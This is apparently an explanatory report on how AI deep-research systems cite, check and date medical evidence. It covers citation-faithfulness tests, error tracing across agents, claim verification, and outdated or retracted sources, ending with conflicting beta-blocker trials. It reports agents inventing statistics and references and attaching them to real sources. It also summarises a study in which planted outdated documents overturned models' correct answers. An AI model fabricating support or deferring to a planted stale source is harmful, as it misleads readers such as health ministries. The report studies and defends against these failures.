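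The average fall was 42 percentage points, although it is reported as 42%. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Opus 4.6 lost 22. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a control that checks only those two would have missed the decline.

### How much of the failure comes from the test?

The factual check scores a citation 1 if the page supports the sentence and 0 if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the judge uncertain. A score of 48% therefore means that 52% of the citations got a 0 for one of these three reasons, and the sentences they were cited for could still be true.

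*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) separated unsupported claims from unverifiable ones for four financial research agents from 2025. Depending on the agent, 11.2% to 34.1% of claims were not in the cited source, and the checkers couldn't verify another 2.9% to 13.1%, for example because a page was inaccessible. Binary scoring would have counted both groups as failures, and unverifiable claims would have made up 21% to 43% of those failures. If 43% of GPT-5.4's failures were unverifiable claims, about 30% of its citations would still be unsupported. Financial reports are a different task, so this only shows that binary scoring could account for a good part of GPT-5.4's failures, but probably not most.

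Truncation is another possible problem. Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words, which may not reach the results section of a journal article. They don't mention a similar limit for the factual check, but if there was one, claims whose evidence came later on the page would have failed.

Two other choices lower the scores. The judge checks each sentence against one source at a time, so sentences that need two sources fail. And the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not intended to cover.

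Truncation would lower scores at every search depth, so it can't easily explain the decline. Judging sources one at a time might explain some of it, because an agent that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine several of them. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. This is plausible, but their test doesn't separate it from the effect of judging sources one at a time.

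They also don't give the number of citations at each depth. GPT-5.4's percentages could come from 11 passes out of 14 at 2 calls and 20 out of 120 at 150 calls, and even with numbers that small, chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Opus 4.6's first and last percentages could come from as few as 4 passes out of 5 and 11 out of 19. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the fairly steady decline in between suggests a real effect.

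Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and there seems to be no published rerun with them. They may not do better. Within the study, Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.9 points above Sonnet 4.5.

### Tracing errors to an agent

A score for the finished report doesn't show where in the system a claim went wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors back through three open-source deep research systems, using 20 research questions. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed text, and a lead agent assembles the report.

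The procedure starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and compares it with what the lead agent received. If the inputs don't entail the sentence, the agent made something up. If they do, the judge model removes any input without a citation and tests again, which shows whether the agent relied on uncited material. The judge then checks whether the sentence has citations, and finally whether the cited sources are enough by themselves, which catches a sentence that combines two sources but names only one. If the agent passes every test, the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the process.

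In Nvidia's AI-Q, the system with the best citations, recall was 58.7%, and 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with the lead agent. About 31% of all the errors were invented content, which is worse for the reader, and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, had a recall of 7.1%, and 95% of its errors were invented content. It often attached a precise but made-up statistic to a real source.

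The 84.7% probably overstates the lead agent's responsibility. The trace starts with the lead agent and stops at the first error, so if a researcher invents a finding and the lead agent then drops its citation, the trace records only the lead agent's error. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output separately, AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences, compared with 30.9% for the lead agent. The labels are also rough, since they matched human annotators' labels in only 76% of 50 test sentences.

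Agents that condensed one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than those that merged several. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets they copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences where they summarised a set of search results. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the lead agent the snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Simply telling the lead agent not to use uncited information raised them to 69.6% and 91.0%. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so the gains may be smaller than they look, but both changes are easy enough to try anyway.

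### Checking claims against passages

The check starts by splitting the text into single claims. "The drugs were safe and reduced deaths by 11%" contains two, and a source may support only one. Each claim must keep the details that limit it, such as the patient group and the follow-up period, or it becomes an overstatement.

Each claim then needs a verbatim quote from its source. Ordinary software can confirm that the quote is in the source, so a model can't pass the check by inventing one. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* describes a ledger of claims and quotes that blocks publication until every claim has a match. The final ledger has 26 entries, one of which the author labelled as original arithmetic. Evidence reports need that label too, because a difference or total the writer calculated may not appear in any source.

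A judge model or a smaller specialised checker then checks whether the passage entails the claim. Its input should contain only the claim, the passage and any context needed to interpret them. *Verifiable by Construction* has two sensible rules for this step. One contradicted point makes the whole claim contradicted, and when the choice between two verdicts is unclear, the judge should return the one that gives the claim less credit.

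Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, applied the last two steps to risk-of-bias assessments. Three models assessed 97 trials from a Cochrane review and explained their answers. Software then retrieved the five passages from the trial report that best matched each answer's wording. GPT-5 labelled each answer as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and provided a quote. The whole process took 50 to 158 seconds per trial.

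The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the answers, although the models mostly agreed with the human reviewers. The paper's abstract reports 90–98% agreement when the answers are reduced to two categories, but its results table shows 78–83% for two of the five types of bias. GPT-5 matched the reviewers every time on overall risk of bias, but its support rate was 37 points lower. A model can therefore judge a trial correctly without giving a reason traceable to the trial's paper.

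Not all of the other 35% to 40% are hallucinations in the ordinary sense. "Not found" means that the evidence wasn't in the five retrieved passages, and support rose as Liang and colleagues increased the number of passages from one to three to five. Some correct answers may also have no passage to quote. If a trial report never mentions how the researchers allocated patients, the right answer is "no information", and the only way to confirm it is to search the whole report. GPT-5 also judged its own answers as well as the other models', and all the trials came from one review.

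Checkers also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same reports and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the checkers on 208 claims that people had labelled. The most lenient checker passed 90% of the supported claims but caught 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but passed 25% of the supported ones. Most of the spread in the unsupported rates came from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

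*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar result for 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck, a small entailment checker, flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a judge model flagged 11.0%, but they overlapped on only 8.7%. Having a person review only the claims that both flagged would save time, but it would miss the 22.4% that only one flagged.

Paying for a stronger model to judge citations may not help much. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judge models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. In one planted error, a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum cited a relevant textbook that defines it as infinite. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with no statistically clear winner. The judges differed in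 how lenient they were, so it is important to test one on labelled examples before relying on its scores.

Numbers need a separate check. In *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, Qi and Pan (2026) gave three older models five trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, for heart failure and asked for a meta-analysis. DeepSeek-R1 processed three of the trials and got 24 of its 82 data points (29.3%) wrong. ChatGPT-4o got all 48 of its data points right but attempted no subgroup analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted no data. The 29.3% isn't a general error rate, because it comes from one run of one model on one topic. On lung cancer drugs, the same model got 5 of 28 data points wrong. Still, the heart failure result shows that a tidy-looking synthesis can contain two dozen errors.

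In Haque and colleagues' test, claims with numbers were supported less often than descriptive claims for all four agents. The gap ranged from 4.5 percentage points for OpenAI's agent to 15.0 for Perplexity's.

To check a number, software should extract the value with its unit, patient group, outcome and time point, then compare them all with the source table. DeepSeek-R1 mixed up the hazard ratios for patients with an ejection fraction above 60% (0.78) and patients at 50–59% (0.79). Both figures are real, so a check that only matched digits would find "0.79" and pass the claim. The difference hardly matters here, but the same error in another table could make a harmful result look beneficial.

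When a claim fails the check, Goo and colleagues' system first looks for a better source among the documents it already has. It ranks them by the words they share with the claim, then has the checker test the top one before moving the citation. This second test is necessary because a passage that contradicts a claim often uses the same words. If no source passes, the system flags the claim for a person instead of deleting it, which is sensible given how many good citations the strict checkers reject. A rewritten claim should be checked again. A report to a ministry should leave out any claim that still has no support.

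### Checks based on the model's own uncertainty

Other methods look for signs that the model is unsure of its answer, without consulting a source. Semantic entropy is one of them. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of answers with meaning j. If all ten answers give a death rate of 8.1%, H is 0. If five give 8.1% and five give 1.8%, H is 1, and the claim needs checking. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty.

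Conformal factuality gives each claim in an answer a confidence score and deletes claims that score below a threshold. The score can be the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. People label the claims in a set of sample answers as true or false, and the system uses these labels to set the threshold so that, for example, at least 90% of new answers should contain no false claim after the deletions.

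Both methods can work when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. An error that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero and a perfect confidence score. The model is likely to repeat an error that comes from an earlier step. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and lead agent passed it on unchanged. Asking that lead agent ten times would probably produce the same claim each time. The conformal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it allows up to 10% of answers to contain an error, and consistent errors are the most likely to get through.

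Goo and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a score that comes from comparing the claim with its cited passage, which can expose a repeated error. They take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported and sort their support scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of such errors, they flag every new citation that scores no higher than the k-th of these, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

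With 99 labelled errors and a target of 90%, k is 90. A new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the 90th-lowest score. This target requires at least nine labelled errors, and a weak checker will flag many good citations to reach it.

The guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled errors are citations to papers on the wrong topic, but the new report's errors are subtle overstatements with high support scores, the system will catch fewer than 90% of them. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on errors from the field where the system will be used, so a health ministry would have to collect and label unsupported citations from its own draft reports.

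## Outdated, superseded and retracted sources

A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong because the source no longer applies. For example, if a report correctly quotes a guideline that a newer version replaced two years ago, the claim will pass any check that only compares it with the cited source.

A source is valid on a given date if its publisher still endorsed it then and nothing had replaced it on the question at hand. Its age doesn't determine whether it is valid. A trial from 1990 may still be the best evidence on a drug if doctors use the drug in the same way today, while a publisher may already have withdrawn a guideline from last spring. Whether a link works doesn't determine validity either, because superseded guidance often stays online and a dead link may have led to guidance that still applies.

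Sometimes the old document is the right one. Suppose a minister asks what the national guidance on a drug was in 2019, and the ministry issued guidance in 2017 and replaced it in 2023. A system that prefers new documents would answer from the 2023 version, and one that accepts only documents dated 2019 would find nothing. The right source is the 2017 document. In general, a document that applied from date *a* until date *b* is the right one for a question about date *t* if

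*a* ≤ *t* < *b*.

If nobody has replaced or withdrawn the document, *b* is still open.

Replaced guidance is still a correct record of the advice doctors had when it was current. But a trial retracted because its data are unreliable was never good evidence, since the data were unreliable from the start. The trial still belongs in an answer about what a committee relied on before the retraction, with a note that the journal later retracted it.

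Outdated information can get into a report in four ways, which need different controls.

| Problem | Example | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own knowledge is outdated | A model trained before the 2025 trials recommends beta-blockers from memory | Retrieve current sources |
| A retrieved document is outdated | The system finds guidance that a newer version has replaced | Record when each document stopped applying |
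| A paper has been retracted | The system pools a trial that a journal has since retracted | Look up every study in a retraction database |
| A review is outdated, though its studies are not | Every trial in a 2020 review still holds, but the review lacks the trials from 2025 | Check when the reviewers last searched, then search for newer studies |

### How one outdated document changes an answer

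*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Both the old and the new answers come from official sources that carry a date.

Without documents, twelve models correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about medical recommendations that had changed years earlier, but only 61% to 90% of questions about recent changes, though the recent questions may also have been harder. Retrieval can prevent outdated answers. When six open-weight models received a document with the current recommendation, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 recent questions.

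Ahmed and colleagues then gave the models an outdated document instead, and counted how often it made them abandon a correct answer:

answers overturned = questions the model gets right alone but wrong with the outdated document / questions it gets right alone

This leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. It counts an unclear answer as wrong.

The neutral version of the prompt contained one line with a year and the old recommendation. It overturned 37% of the correct medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

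Retrieval systems often instruct the model to answer from the retrieved documents rather than from memory. This may reduce hallucination, but it also makes an outdated document more harmful.

With the instruction, the document overturned 17% to 91% of correct answers, depending on the field and which of the four open-weight models was tested. Rates were highest in medicine and lowest in software. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In medicine, the document overturned 91% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-70B and 66% from the 8B version.

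GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of those answers (89%). The rate was much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small.

The 89% figure appears to come from the prompt that included an instruction to follow the document, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would accept an old page when its own search had also returned newer ones. The test document was only a sentence or so long, and it left out the issuing body, the reasoning and any other context that might lead a model to reject it.

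### Dates and end dates

For 50 of the reversals, official sources made clear when the old recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one. The measure here is

change in reliance = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it stops applying.

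A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two larger models switched answers on 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. When it also gave the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers on all 50 in both formats, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on 47 or 50, depending on the format.

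Ahmed and colleagues describe the first result as a failure to judge when a document deserves trust. That is a little harsh, because the prompt with dates only contained no sign that anything had changed. Guidance from 2015 may still apply in 2024, and a model that hadn't learned about the change in training had no way to work it out. The explicit version is a much easier task, since the model only has to compare two dates. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a system should supply the end date rather than expect the model to infer it from the publication date.

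The smaller models did poorly even with the end date, so it is safer to have ordinary software make the comparison.

Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't work well either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated ones "uncertain". Even when a model expressed doubt about a document, it often followed that document when asked the medical question in a separate prompt. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned its correct answer in 35 of 53 such cases.

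### Should a system prefer the newest source?

Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep outdated documents away from the model by re-ranking the search results. Their index held one current and two outdated documents per question. The software took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scored each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance.

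Suppose the index runs from 2005 to 2025, and similarity and recency have equal weight. The old guidance, from 2018, has a similarity of 0.85 and a recency of 13/20, or 0.65, so it scores 0.425 + 0.325 = 0.75. The new guidance, from 2025, has a similarity of 0.75, so it scores 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875 and correctly ranks first. But a 2025 page that barely touches the subject, with a similarity of 0.55, would score 0.775 and also outrank the 2018 guidance, which would be a bad result if that guidance were still in force.

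Re-ranking with correct dates lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. One of the four reductions could be due to chance. After re-ranking, the models still lost 53% to 61% of their correct answers. One reason may be that the recency score depends on the range of years in the whole index. In the example, a three-year gap is worth only 0.075 points, which a slightly closer match in wording can cancel out.

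*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that making a search engine favour recent pages reduced outdated answers but also current ones. The engine searched current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. Without any adjustment for age, the top five results included a page with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. When the engine favoured recent pages, outdated answers appeared for only 50% of questions, but current answers also fell to 70%. Recently edited pages on other subjects probably displaced some of the pages with current answers.

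Putting the newest passage first in the prompt is not enough either. It improved the answers of Llama-3.1-70B but badly damaged those of Qwen2.5-7B, which did better with the oldest passage first. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the order of passages is worth testing for any new system. The old passages also came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they were probably harder to tell apart from current passages than most outdated web pages would be.

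The rule "prefer the newest source" rests on several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

Re-ranking by date depends on the dates being right. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the documents incorrect dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document, and most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the dates. A website may show the date of its last redesign, which would make old guidance look new.

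It also assumes that the newer source answers the same question. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that a page can be recent without being relevant. For instance, newer guidance for children doesn't settle a question about adults.

A newer source on the same question may not replace an older one. For example, a cohort study from 2026 wouldn't replace the 2025 analysis of five randomised trials of beta-blockers. A recommendation may also be outdated in one country and current in another, depending on which body issued it. Ahmed and colleagues mention routine beta-blockers for patients whose hearts still pump normally as a recommendation that guideline bodies later withdrew or narrowed, but American guidelines kept it in 2025. If two current sources disagree, the system has a source conflict, which their dates can't resolve.

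New research has also had less time for anyone to find its faults. The median time from publication to retraction is 21.3 months for retracted trials, so a system that always prioritizes the latest trials will prioritize those with the least scrutiny.

Finally, the rule assumes that the question is about today, which isn't true of the minister's question about 2019.

The rule works fairly well for successive versions of one document from the same issuer, but the system should still choose the version in force, because an issuer may publish new guidance before it takes effect.

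### What retracted trials do to a synthesis

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported the 21.3-month figure in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the first study in the VITALITY project. They took 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly and reran each without the retracted trials.

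The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Both changed in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

One review compared the drugs droperidol and granisetron for nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials included, the risk ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33).

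The 16.0% should be interpreted with care because removing any trial leaves less data, which can be enough to make a result lose significance. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their results with the effect of removing a sound trial of the same size. Changes in direction are harder to explain this way, though they can also happen by chance when the effect is close to zero. Small meta-analyses were more likely to change, as one would expect.

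Xu and colleagues also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from the 68 most seriously affected reviews. The recommendations in these documents weren't necessarily wrong. The guideline that cited the nausea review, for example, didn't use the result above.

The most useful finding for designing controls is when the retractions happened. Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. A lookup just before publication could have caught those. In the other 523, every retraction came later, so only repeated checks after publication could have found the problem. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite earlier research in which only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. An AI system that relies on published reviews will therefore use retracted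 trials unless it checks the status of each trial in those reviews.

### Can AI systems recognise retracted papers?

A language model can't be relied on to identify retracted articles from its training data alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough that the retractions could have appeared in the training data. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. When the models did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

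The models rarely raised false alarms. Given titles and abstracts from a comparison set of 34,070 articles in good standing, they made 28 false claims of retraction and nearly 49,000 correct statements that an article was not retracted. But retractions are also rare, averaging about 11 per 10,000 papers according to Mo and colleagues. If the models did as well on ordinary papers as on famous ones, then in every 10,000 papers they would correctly flag about 2 of the 11 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 6 others, so most of their warnings would be false.

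Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles in the comparison set contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged such errors in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. A model's critique of a paper therefore can't replace a lookup.

As Thelwall points out, none of this shows how well a system does when it can search the web. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools, including three for literature search, between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted articles, ten heavily cited and five recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

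ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 articles. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't manage this for any article. The standard was strict, since one wrong answer out of five counted as failure, and calling an article "heavily criticized" didn't count as saying it was retracted. The number of topic overviews, out of 15, that cited the retracted article without a warning ranged from 2 for Microsoft Copilot to 8 for SciSpace. A tool that failed to find the article would also have avoided this error, so a low count doesn't mean that a tool checked for retractions. Paid versions and newer models may do better, but being able to search didn't ensure that a tool looked for retractions.

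In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT used 74 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in its answers, Grok used 69 and DeepSeek used one. (Elsewhere the paper gives 53 for Grok.) *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of the articles, but 84 is the number that at least one model used (74 + 69 − 59, because ChatGPT and Grok had 59 in common). ChatGPT also mentioned the retraction in well over half of its 74 cases, and Grok did so in 32. The questions were leading, as each was written to point to a particular retracted article. DeepSeek's low number doesn't show that it was more reliable, because it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers.

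### The retraction-aware score

Chauhan proposes a score for how well a system handles retractions:

retraction-aware score = 1 − retracted works cited as support without a warning / all works cited as support

If a report cites 50 works as support and one is a retracted trial, cited without mentioning the retraction, the report scores 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. A citation that mentions the retraction doesn't lower the score. A report with no citations gets the maximum score of 1.

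Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998, and warns that this isn't reassuring, mainly because retractions are rare. At a rate of 11 per 10,000, a system that picked papers at random and never checked their status would score about 0.999. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system checks every paper or happens to work on a topic with few retractions.

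It also gives every citation the same weight. In another example from Xu and colleagues, a meta-analysis of two fertility drugs included four trials, and removing the one that had been retracted changed the direction of the result. If a report cited those four trials and 96 other sources, it would score 0.99, even though its main conclusion might depend on the retracted trial.

A better test would use topics with known retracted papers and measure the share of those papers that the system flags or excludes. It should also rerun the synthesis without any retracted papers the system missed, to see whether the conclusion changes.

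### Keeping sources up to date

The most direct control is a validity record for each recommendation. A whole document is often too large a unit, because a new guideline may change one recommendation and leave the rest alone. An invented record for the minister's question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Applies to | Adults after a heart attack, national health service |
| Applies from | 1 March 2017 |
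| Applies until | 30 June 2023 |
| Replaced by | Recommendation 4 of the 2023 guideline |
| Status | Superseded |
| Last checked | 15 September 2026 |

Software compares these dates with the date of the question. For a question about 2026, it excludes the old recommendation and follows the "replaced by" field to the new one. For a question about 2019, it uses the old recommendation and excludes the new one. If the old text has to stay in the prompt for comparison, the prompt should include the date that text stopped applying, as in the test where the larger models did well.

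Filling in the record is the hard part because issuers don't always state what a new document replaces, and a model that extracts the dates can get them wrong. An empty "applies until" field should therefore mean that nobody had found an end date at the last check, not that the recommendation is still valid. A person should confirm the record for any guidance that the main conclusions depend on.

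Retraction lookups need their own schedule:

1. **At intake.** Software looks up each study's DOI and title in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref now owns and makes available for automated lookups. Xu and colleagues recommend checking several databases, including PubMed and Scopus.
2. **Inside reviews.** If the report relies on a published review, the software also looks up the trials that the review pooled.
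3. **Before release.** The software repeats the lookup, because months may have passed since intake.
4. **After release.** The lookup continues on a fixed schedule for as long as people use the report.

If the lookup finds a retraction, the team removes the study, pools the remaining studies again and records how the result changed. If the journal has published only an expression of concern, a person should decide what to do. A fabricated study that no journal has retracted will pass all four steps, so other controls are needed to catch it.

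Search dates matter as much as publication dates because reviews take so long to produce that one published this year can rely on a search from two years ago. Every report should give the date of its last search, and the system should look for studies published since each cited review's search ended. For a question about the past, the search also needs an end date to exclude later studies.

The team should also decide in advance what will trigger an update. A replaced guideline or retracted trial that supported a main conclusion is an obvious trigger. A new trial is harder to judge, because a result that looks unremarkable by itself can change the pooled result.

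The trials in the umbrella review of beta-blockers gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01). If a new trial found 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03), neither result would establish an effect on its own. But if the true effect doesn't vary between trials, pooling them would give 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98), an interval that excludes 1. A system that updated the review only after a new trial with a significant result would miss this reason to update.

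A living review is a systematic review whose team keeps repeating the search, for example every month, and adds new studies as they appear. AI screening reduces the work, but people still have to decide whether a new study changes the conclusion. A living review is most useful when new trials are likely and a decision depends on them. The team should use a statistical rule that allows for repeated looks at the data, because if it tests for significance after every new trial, it may eventually find an effect by chance. When the team stops searching, it should say so on the review, or readers will go on treating the review as up to date.

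## When sources disagree

Checking dates doesn't settle every disagreement. REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, the two large beta-blocker trials of 2025, were published at the same time with conflicting results, so a system that found both couldn't discard either as outdated.

Sources that seem to conflict often answer different questions. A reviewer should check five other explanations before treating a conflict as real.

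| Explanation | Example | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different questions | One trial tests starting a drug, another tests stopping it | Intervention, comparator and outcome |
| Different dates | A trial from before modern heart-attack care contradicts a recent one | When doctors treated the patients |
| Different populations | One trial includes weaker hearts, another excludes them | Eligibility criteria |
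| Chance | A small trial misses an effect that a large one finds | Confidence intervals |
| Error | Someone swapped the two groups when copying out the results | The original table |

If none of these explains the difference, the sources really disagree. Two guideline panels can also read the same trials correctly and give different advice because they weigh side effects and costs differently, and more evidence may not settle that disagreement.

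Published reviews sometimes mix different questions too. *Beta-Blockers in Patients with Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Left Ventricular Ejection*, a meta-analysis from before the 2025 trials, pooled three trials with 9,512 patients and found no effect. In one of them, ABYSS, the patients were already taking beta-blockers, and about half stopped. Whether to stop the drugs is a different question from whether to start them after a heart attack. ABYSS also included 338 patients with an ejection fraction of 40–50%, although the review was about patients whose hearts pump normally.

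### Four beta-blocker results

Four recent trial reports compared beta-blockers with no beta-blockers after a heart attack. One of them, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, combines a Norwegian and a Danish trial, so it counts as one result here.

| Trial | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPITAL-RCT | 40% or above | Death, heart attack, or hospital admission for heart failure or acute coronary syndrome | No clear difference (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.16) |
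| REDUCE-AMI | 50% or above | Death or heart attack | No reduction |
| REBOOT | Above 40% | Death, heart attack or hospital admission for heart failure | No reduction |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | 40% or above | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous heart rhythm | Reduction (hazard ratio 0.85) |

The CAPITAL-RCT figures come from *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*. For BETAMI-DANBLOCK, the American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) gives 394 events among 2,783 patients on beta-blockers (14.2%) and 454 among 2,791 patients not on them (16.3%). *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Ibanez, Latini, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) reports that REBOOT found no reduction after a median of 3.7 years.

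Counting results for and against a treatment ignores the size and precision of each estimated effect. Here, the count is three against beta-blockers and one in favour. CAPITAL-RCT counts as against, even though its estimated benefit is larger than the one in BETAMI-DANBLOCK. The trial was small, so its interval also includes no effect and some harm.

Counting how many trials found a benefit can even become less reliable as evidence accumulates. Suppose that a drug works, but each trial is so small that it has only a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. The chance that most trials find one is 32% with five trials and 17% with 21, although pooling 21 trials would give a much more precise estimate than pooling five. Counting documents can also count the same patients more than once. The BETAMI-DANBLOCK patients, for example, appear in the trial report, in both pooled analyses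 of 2025 and in any news story about them.

### Heterogeneity and subgroups

Evidence synthesis asks instead whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Reviewers call this heterogeneity. For *k* results with effects yᵢ and standard errors sᵢ, let ȳ be the average effect, weighted by wᵢ = 1/sᵢ². Then

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

I² = 100% × (Q − (k − 1)) / Q.

If the true effect is the same in every study, Q averages k − 1. I² is therefore the share of the observed variation that exceeds what chance would produce, and reviewers set it to zero when the formula gives a negative number.

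The two pooled analyses of 2025, for example, both used individual patient records, which let researchers apply one outcome (death, heart attack or heart failure) across trials that had used different ones. According to *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, the 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49% had 3.26 events per 100 patient-years on beta-blockers and 4.30 without them, a ratio of about 0.76 (p = 0.031). For the 17,801 patients at 50% or above, *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* gives a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.07, which implies a hazard ratio of about 0.97.

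Working back from the p-value and the interval gives standard errors of roughly 0.13 and 0.05. Q is about 3 and I² about 67%, which many reviewers would call substantial. Yet if the drugs worked equally well in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. With only two results, I² is a very rough measure. It also measures heterogeneity as a share of the total variation, not as an amount, so it can be high for huge trials with tiny differences and low for small trials with worrying ones.

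The 8% also matters because a statistically significant result below 50% and a non-significant one above it don't establish that beta-blockers work only below 50%. The proper test compares the two effects with each other, and that comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. A subgroup result generally deserves more trust if researchers planned it in advance, tested few other subgroups and had a biological reason to expect it. Jernberg describes both pooled analyses as planned in advance, and a benefit at 40–49% is plausible because beta-blockers already had an established benefit below 40%.

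### How much does pumping function explain?

*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a systematic review, suggests that BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a benefit partly because it enrolled more patients in the 40–49% range than REBOOT did. The numbers only weakly support this explanation.

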